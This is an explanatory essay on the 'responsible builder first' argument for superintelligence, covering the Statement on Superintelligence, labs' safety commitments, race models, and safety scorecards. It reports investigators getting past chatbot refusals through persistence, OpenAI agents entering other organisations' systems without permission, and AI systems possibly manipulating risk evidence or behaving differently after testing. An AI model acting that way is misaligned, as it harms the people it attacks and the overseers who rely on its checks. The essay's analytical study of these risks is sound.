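# Who Qualifies as a Responsible Builder of Superintelligence, and Who Decides

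## What does it mean to say that a responsible builder should go first?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying. In 2025 and 2026, scientists, politicians and the companies argued over whether governments should forbid it. Some opponents of a ban reply that careless people would keep trying to build it anyway, so a careful developer should build it first. This responsible-builder-first argument depends on a test of who is responsible and on someone entitled to apply that test.

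The best-known texts in favour of having careful developers at the front concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) or "powerful AI", both of which set a lower bar than superintelligence. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The arguments in these texts apply to superintelligence only if whoever builds AGI or powerful AI can soon build superintelligence too. Amodei gives a reason to expect this when he says that AI may be only a year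 or two from building its own successor without human help.

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese survey of the American industry from August 2026, covers four: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and xAI, which had merged with the rocket company SpaceX. By late November the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, were about level. Parekh's newsletter comparison, *AI* (2026), gave both the same model score and valued each at well over a trillion dollars. That month, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described growing alarm at evidence from both companies that AI was close to training a more powerful successor by itself. Some people thought this could happen by the summer of 2027.

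### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon called for a ban, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) records. The text they signed, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, is one sentence long. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until two conditions hold:

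1. there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
2. the project has "strong public buy-in".

The Statement went on to gather more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

A ban of this kind is conditional and lapses when its conditions are met. The computer scientist Stuart Russell relied on this point in a comment quoted in the organiser's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). He described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. The release also defines superintelligence more loosely than the Statement does, as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks rather than significantly outperform them on "essentially all" of them. A ban based on the looser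 definition would take effect sooner, on weaker systems.

The Statement does not specify who would declare that scientists agree or who would measure public support. This was deliberate, or at least its defenders considered it a virtue. The blogger thezvi, who signed the Statement, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that its purpose was to make opposition to a rush visible, and that detailed policy could follow. The policy analyst Dean Ball disagreed. Ball worried that enforcement would need a dangerously powerful global authority, and could not see how existing research would proceed under a rule of "until proven safe". thezvi reads the prohibition narrowly, as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. thezvi also asks critics who find a ban unacceptable whether they want superintelligence as soon as someone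 can make it.

The responsible-builder-first argument is one way to reject that. People can support it while believing that superintelligence is dangerous, as its prominent supporters clearly do. They accept much of the danger that moved the signatories, and conclude that it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the argument goes like this:

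1. Someone will build superintelligence, whatever any one developer or country decides.
2. Who builds it first changes the outcome.
3. At least one developer is careful enough to build it.
4. Other people can identify that developer in time.
5. That developer can get there first.

Therefore governments should not prohibit superintelligence, and the careful developer should build it.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. An argument can therefore be weak as a whole even when each premise is likely to be true. This calculation alone doesn't settle the question, because the premises are not in fact independent and the case for a ban also depends on assumptions, namely that states would agree to one and could enforce it.

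Amodei states the inevitability premise most clearly. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, requiring little more than data and raw computation. If one company declined to build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue because no one can make them stop. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, rejects this premise in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He begins his case for a ban with hardware, arguing that only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, so governments could count the computation, cap it and check that the caps hold. He adds that humanity has set limits before, for instance on nuclear technology and eugenics.

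The two positions are closer than they look, because Amodei's plan to deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies for a few years depends on the same narrow supply chain as Aguirre's caps. They disagree about how long control of that supply chain could last and whether rival governments would ever accept limits on themselves. These are political forecasts, and believing them affects how they turn out, because a developer who is sure that others will build has a reason to hurry. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, treats inevitability as a story that the builders themselves spread, together with the claim that only they can keep everyone safe.

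It matters who builds superintelligence first partly because a careful builder might make a system that people can control. But that would not by itself prevent a careless builder from succeeding a few months later. The first builder must also use its lead, either to defend the world against later systems or to stop rivals from finishing theirs. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in October 2026 about three proposals that the industry had discussed. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI models run. Under that proposal, the first builder could also be the last, and choosing the builder would mean choosing who may disarm everybody else.

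Other writers think it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that no state gains if any actor builds something that no one can control. Its author wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition for a global ban. If these writers are right about control, a careful builder and a careless one would produce the same outcome. The second premise therefore depends on the third, that somebody is careful enough to make a difference. That premise is harder to defend given Aguirre's observation that each company or country in the race believes it will be the best steward of the power it seeks.

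The first premise is also in tension with the fifth, because building carefully takes time, and the faster others can follow, the shorter any lead will be. Amodei recognizes this problem, and the export controls he proposes are meant to give democracies a buffer that they can "spend" on building more carefully while still beating the autocracies. Within the democracies, he wants a common legal framework, with industry standards and regulation, to manage the race between companies. His argument therefore supports a group of countries going first, but it does not show that any particular company should.

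### Early forms of the argument

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an unusually self-denying version of the argument. The company feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

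The clause allows for the possibility that the responsible builder is somebody else. OpenAI also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed. Yet the same Charter commits the company to staying at the cutting edge, on the ground that advocacy alone would not be enough. It names no one to decide whether a rival is safety-conscious or has a better-than-even chance of success, so that decision fell to OpenAI by default. OpenAI would have to stop competing if it decided that a rival qualified, which gave it a strong reason to decide otherwise.

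OpenAI once presented the clause as a real constraint, and its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it among the features of the company's structure that align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026, Altman's new statement of principles, *Our principles* (2026), omitted the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman instead proposes spreading power more widely. He argues that democratic processes, and not AI labs alone, should settle the key decisions, and that OpenAI may at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers on serious safety problems before it goes further. In a blog post that Euronews quotes, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should have, which differs from the idea that the right party should hold it. The timing matters because by November 2026 Anthropic had drawn level and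 people were talking of self-improving AI within a year, so the clause's two-year trigger would have been a practical question.

Anthropic's founding case was initially more about research than winning. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons why a safety-minded organisation needs the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers have to see how methods change with scale. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of that will probably have to come from large models. The company admitted that safety-motivated work might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Consistent with its argument, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it only when the gap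 between it and the best public models had narrowed.

The 2023 document also describes a case in which Anthropic should not build. The company stated that no one knew how to train very powerful AI to behave well reliably, and sketched three scenarios, ranging from one in which existing techniques are nearly enough to one in which safety is essentially unsolvable. In the last, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and the company's job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. If Anthropic means this, its position is closer to the Statement on Superintelligence than one might expect from a frontier company. But Anthropic conceded that the worst scenario might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist. A developer that waits for a clear sign may therefore have already built them.

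By 2026 the case had become shorter. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its models, describes the company's position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This argument is conditional, and it supports being at the frontier, not necessarily being first. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, thezvi, an outside reader, took the message to be that Anthropic must build it first, the right way. That overstates the text, but it is not an unfair description of a company that shares the lead and regards commercial success as central to its mission. Anthropic made a related argument in the revised safety policy that Futurism covered in February 2026, warning that if one developer paused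 while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

### Two questions inside the fourth premise

All these texts pass quickly over the premise that other people can identify the careful developer. That premise raises two separate questions. The first is about the criterion, the property a developer must have to count as qualified. The second is about the adjudicator, the person or body that applies the criteria and whose verdict counts. A driving test has both a list of manoeuvres and an examiner, and nobody would accept a licence that a driver had issued to himself, however good the list.

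OpenAI's Charter had a vague criterion, "value-aligned, safety-conscious", and no independent adjudicator. Anthropic's "safety-focused" has the same two weaknesses. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for the technology instead of the builder, but it doesn't name a judge either. A vague criterion lets almost any developer pass. Even a precise criterion may not help much if the adjudicator has a stake in the result, because a developer judging itself can interpret the evidence in its own favor. An adjudicator needs legitimacy as well as skill, and even a panel of excellent engineers could lack the right to make decisions that bind others.

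Candidates for the role were already coming forward in the autumn of 2026. The Information reported in October that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 30 November 2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted the labs to agree on limits among themselves, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

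The four competing criteria for a responsible builder are a developer's safety record, a company structure that can hold it to its promises, verification by outsiders, and accountability to a state. Companies could certify themselves, or a national government, an international body, or the public could decide whether they qualify.

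## Is it enough to be safer than one's rivals?

A developer can count as responsible by a relative standard, if it carries less risk than whoever would build superintelligence in its place, or by an absolute standard, if it is safe enough that somebody should permit it to build at all. The responsible-builder-first argument relies only on the relative standard, because its purpose is to put the better builder ahead. The Statement on Superintelligence sets an absolute standard, because it demands scientific consensus on safety and makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are riskier. So does Aguirre, who wants extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops the most dangerous systems.

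People who hear a company called the responsible one can easily assume that its product is safe, when the evidence may show only that its competitors are worse. Outside groups that grade the companies against each other can add to the confusion, because a top grade shows only that a company did better than the others.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that the company used to promise to bring the "absolute risk levels" of its models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy included a commitment to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and made the absolute standard a recommendation for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

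Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its position relative to competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. If one competitor merely adopts a better precaution at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to catch up but may not delay.

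These promises do not cover a careless rival close behind, which is the case the responsible-builder-first argument is about. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. One defence of the change is that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the rewrite, notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

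OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause, under which the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", which is a relative standard.

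### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much the relative standard leaves open. Suppose a careful builder has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, its rival has a 30% chance, and a prohibition would hold with probability *q*. If the prohibition fails, the rival builds, so the risk under a prohibition is 30% × (1 − *q*).

If building first is certain to pre-empt the rival, it carries a 10% risk. The prohibition is safer when 30% × (1 − *q*) is less than 10%, or when *q* is above two thirds. On these numbers, someone who thinks the prohibition has an even chance of holding should prefer the careful builder.

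Suppose that building first pre-empts the rival only half the time. The careful builder still poses a 10% risk. In the 90% of cases where nothing goes wrong, the rival builds anyway half the time, with a 30% risk. The total risk is 10% + (90% × 50% × 30%), or 23.5%, so the prohibition is now safer once *q* exceeds about 22%. If the chance of pre-emption falls below about 26%, building first is more dangerous than letting the rival build alone, so even a ban that was certain to fail would be safer.

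The calculation assumes one rival, independent risks, and catastrophes that are equally bad whoever causes them. It also assumes that the careful builder stays out if the ban collapses. It counts only catastrophe, so it omits the benefits lost by delay, such as cures that arrive too late for people who are ill today. The answer changes considerably when these assumptions change.

| Assumption | The ban is safer when *q* exceeds |
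|---|---|
| Building first surely pre-empts the rival | 67% |
| Building first pre-empts the rival half the time | 22% |
| Pre-emption is sure, but whoever breaks the ban is more reckless, with a 50% risk | 80% |
| Pre-emption is sure, but safety research during the ban cuts the rival's risk to 20% | 50% |
| Pre-emption is sure, but the benefits lost while a ban holds are as bad as a 2% risk of catastrophe | 71% |

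If a builder is certain to pre-empt its rival and nothing else changes, only the ratio of their risks matters. A builder with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe would pass the same test if its rival's chance were 90%. Few people would call that builder responsible in the absolute sense.

The inputs are guesses, and the developers have a stake in their values. If several developers each estimate their own risk, the one that most underestimates it is the most likely to go ahead. This is called the unilateralist's curse. The value of *q* depends on whether governments could enforce a global ban, which is a separate dispute. The chance of pre-emption deserves as much attention as these two inputs, but advocates of a responsible builder seldom quantify it.

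### How a race wears down precautions

The calculation treats the careful builder's 10% as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a reason to doubt this. It models several teams competing to build the first AI.

Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

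A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε:

1. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ.
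2. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ.
3. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous. That matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.
4. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

When µ and *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance is 80%. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so a team has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous, but it gains the same advantage from doing so. Halving the enmity, *e*, would make two teams completely safe and reduce the risk with five to 60%.

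Knowledge can make matters worse. If all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader knows how much safety it can afford. It sets *s* equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, because at that level the runner-up no longer gains by taking more risk to overtake it. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weaker ones take the bigger risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and *e* is 1:

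| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

There are two exceptions. Extra teams reduce the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters far more than corner-cutting. At µ = 10, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. When enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know every team's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

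All teams in this model dislike disaster equally, and their precautions depend on how close the race is and how much they mind losing. If competition raised the careful builder's risk in the worked example from 10% to 20%, a ban would need only a one-in-three chance of holding to be the safer choice, even if the careful builder were certain to pre-empt its rivals.

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If capabilities run ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and at high levels racing no longer is. Hidden progress makes restraint harder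 in this model because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The 2013 model found instead that knowing a rival's position increases the danger, because its teams could use that knowledge only to work out how much safety to give up, not to detect a broken truce and respond.

### Does a careful entrant slow the race?

A company that joins the race to make it safer also adds a competitor. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate the size of that effect. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, while all the labs share the danger.

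In an illustrative scenario with three labs racing, the takeoff takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the labs instead follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the takeoff takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. With two racing labs, the risk is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%. The 75% is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

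This comparison assumes that added labs behave like the existing ones, so it may be unfair to an entrant that does hold back. Gan therefore also considers one lab that limits itself while the others respond as they please. Its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry benefits much less than if the same limit bound everyone. A small act of restraint can even make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what the labs would keep without winning it. More safety work also helps less than one might hope. When every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs race harder, and the risk falls from 75% to about 54%.

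Position also affected people's choices in a laboratory game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while watching an opponent. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A careful entrant might therefore encourage rivals to be careful by setting an example, but also provoke them to be reckless by taking the lead. The game doesn't support the idea that a careful leader makes everyone else more careful, though it is very different from real decisions in a company.

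Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. OpenAI's abandoned promise to assist a careful rival would have had roughly that effect. Adding another competitor has the opposite effect, unless the entrant replaces a worse developer or changes how the others behave.

### Why superintelligence has no reactor-style risk target

Some industries do have absolute safety targets. American nuclear regulators use benchmarks of about one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation and one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 years. At those rates, a reactor running for forty years has roughly a 0.4% chance of core damage and a 0.04% chance of a large early release. The careful builder's 10% is 250 times the chance of a large early release, and a reactor accident does not threaten everyone on Earth.

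Engineers can estimate such small probabilities because they know how reactors fail. They list the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and lost power that would lead to an accident, use test and operating records to estimate how often each failure happens, and combine the results. Nobody can yet make such a list for superintelligence. There is no operating record, and the worst failures may come from a system that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards. Anthropic concedes that it cannot say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It also warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and might manipulate the evidence.

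In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment and superalignment teams before resigning, ranks the kinds of evidence that an AI system is safe. The strongest is mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, and the weakest is "vibes". Just below proof is a solid theory that allows precise estimates of risk, which he considers possible in nuclear physics but probably out of reach in AI. Next is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, provided that tests support it and the scientific community broadly accepts it. Well below that, developers have seen dangerous behaviour and patched it without understanding the cause. Saunders finds this unacceptable where the risk is catastrophic, because nobody would know how many similar faults remained.

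Even a perfect method would not settle how much risk is too much. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders says that a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high. The builder in the worked example poses a hundred times that risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

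A developer can be safer than its rivals and still fail an absolute standard, even one that isn't quantified. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the labs had shared safety bars. By this account, the leading companies were all approaching the limit of what they could responsibly do, and being the safest among them would not change that limit.

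### Principles for a developer tempted to race

Saunders defines racing by its justification. A developer is racing when it does something that would otherwise be bad for other people, on the ground that the world is better off if it wins than if someone else does. The responsible-builder-first argument fits this description closely. His eight principles are meant to work even for a developer that has misjudged its situation:

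1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow, and involve people with no conflict of interest.
2. Impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit.
3. Have an exit strategy, with written conditions for stopping.
4. Keep accurate intelligence about the race.
5. Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously attempt the alternatives.
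7. Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles.

Several of these directly affect the break-even calculation. The fourth concerns the chance that a rival would build superintelligence at all. Saunders warns against racing a competitor that keeps close by copying the leader, since it may be unable to overtake. The fifth concerns the size of the gap between 10% and 30%. Saunders thinks some Western labs are more responsible than others, but calls the size of the difference uncertain. The sixth concerns *q*. Diplomacy takes few resources compared with a race, and nobody can learn whether it would work without trying it.

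Saunders's main example is the Manhattan Project. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat resigned once it was clear that Germany would not, but the project continued and the United States used the weapon on Japan. Leo Szilárd and other scientists had petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender first, but the petition never reached him. Careful people had helped start the race but could not control how it ended. Saunders thinks an AI company could realistically leave the race by no longer making models more capable and instead making existing ones reliable, since sending everyone home would achieve little.

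He began to think about these rules during a dispute at OpenAI. An early draft of its safety framework did not say whether the company would release a system it rated a "Critical" risk, and a senior executive suggested that it might want to. After Saunders and others objected, OpenAI committed not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk, though the chief executive remained the main judge of whether it had.

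The second principle is demanding. Saunders thinks benefits only 1.1 times the harms would not justify a risky decision, but benefits ten times the harms might, if the developer were confident that its estimates were not off by a factor of ten. He would prefer a safety case showing that risk stays below an acceptable limit, however useful the system is. He fears that nobody will understand AI well enough to make one, so he falls back on weighing risks against benefits. Even this is stricter than a comparison with rivals, because the developer must count the risks it imposes on everybody and let independent people check the calculation.

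People who think that rivals will build regardless have a serious reply, which is that principles restrain only those who adopt them. If a ban has no chance of holding, a careful developer that stands aside has in effect chosen the rival's 30% risk over its own 10%. Anthropic adds that a responsible developer that falls behind also loses its ability to do safety research. In the worked example, if the careful builder's research and example cut the rival's risk from 30% to below about 22%, building first would be safer even if it did not stop the rival from building afterwards.

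The reply is right that an absolute standard kept by one company can leave the world no safer. But it still needs evidence that the company has a good chance of pre-empting its rival or would really improve the rival's conduct, and a developer's confidence in its own good intentions isn't evidence of either. The reply also assumes that rivals will build regardless. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. Poor monitoring then turns the contest into a war of attrition, in which each firm waits for the other to give up. Firms in that position are building because their rivals are, so it may be wrong to say they would build regardless.

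By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition acknowledging that no lab could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They wanted Washington to support an international framework that could slow every lab.

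## What can a developer's safety record show?

The most obvious way to judge a builder is by its past conduct. A developer's safety record consists of the tests it has run, the rules it has set itself, the harm its systems have caused and how it responded. Several organisations score parts of this record, but their scores measure different things and are easy to confuse.

### The AI Safety Index

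The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition, which came out in July, compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment, meaning the tests that companies run on their main models;
- current harms, including results on safety tests and past incidents;
- safety frameworks, the written rules by which companies manage severe risks;
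- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
- governance and accountability;
- information sharing.

The institute collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence, decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

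| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six domains, while OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, where none got above a D+ and six failed. According to the Future of Life Institute, even the top three had no explicit safety strategy, and they scored better than the rest only because they had done more research and supported outside researchers more. One grader called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

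Existential safety is the domain that matters most for the responsible-builder-first argument, but the overall grade obscures how developers score on it. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information helps offset its D+ for existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same letter grade for existential safety, so that grade is little help in choosing between the two leading developers.

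The graders judged the companies against absolute standards instead of ranking them, so the low grades are more informative than the companies' order. But a D+ does not translate into a probability of catastrophe, so it cannot replace the guesses of 10% and 30% in the break-even calculation.

Only one of the nine indicators in the index's current harms domain covers actual incidents. If the graders had weighted every indicator equally, a company's history of major incidents would have determined about 2% of its overall score. A separate indicator covers how companies report incidents to governments.

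### Objections to the index

The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral. It organised the Statement on Superintelligence and, in early 2026, launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Statement. A company that intends to build superintelligence can hardly endorse it, so it loses marks for holding the position that the responsible-builder-first argument defends. Among the graders, Stuart Russell publicly supported the Statement, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

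The effect of the endorsement indicator looks small. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only leader among the nine companies to have signed, yet Z.ai got a D for information sharing, the domain that contains the indicator. Anthropic got the top grade there although only six of its staff had signed. If the graders were too harsh on all the companies, the grades would be too low but the order might still be right. The indicator on public policy is more likely to affect the order, because it favours companies that support safety laws, and Anthropic did well on it.

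A more serious weakness is that most of the evidence comes from the companies. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what they report and has to assume they are truthful. It also has trouble telling a careless company from a secretive one. For example, it could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. A company that publishes detailed policies and follows them badly could outscore one that is careful but publishes little.

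Small changes in the grades mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a C in the 2026 edition, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, and the institute had added two indicators and a new grader between the two editions. One passage of the 2026 report still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+.

### Scores for written rules and for refusals

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined a narrower part of the record, the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides which are too large and responds to them, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. They gave reasons and suggested improvements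 for each of the 780 scores.

The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company could reach 54% just by adopting its peers' best practice on each criterion, so inexperience cannot fully explain the low scores.

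Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks on the promises they contain, not on whether companies kept them. Companies can also change their promises. Anthropic's score of 34% predates its retreat from an absolute standard in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

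Anthropic came first in both exercises, but the two results are only partly independent. The index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, the non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their work.

On 1 December 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a scorecard with a very similar name, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index. It measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It has to measure both because a model that refused everything would otherwise come top. The score combines five sets of tests and gives more weight to refusals. For now it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgment such as bias and manipulation.

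Artificial Analysis wants to help customers choose a model, and its score is useful for that. The score does not measure whether the developer can control its own systems, keeps its promises or tells people when something goes wrong. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still break into a computer while trying to finish an innocent task. The firm cites recent incidents of this sort as a reason for its work, but it has left harmful use of software tools, among other topics, for later versions.

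Refusals may also be less reliable than they look. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and with damaging infrastructure. All four refused at first, but the investigators persisted, and in under 12 hours per chatbot they got information from each that the office judged viable for planning an attack. Artificial Analysis tests whether refusals hold up under common kinds of pressure, but a determined person can keep trying for longer than a test does.

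### The intrusions by OpenAI's agents

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Over the following months, it emerged that AI agents from OpenAI had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by using the internet.

The public first heard about this from a victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 16 July, the company disclosed that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent. It had called in law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

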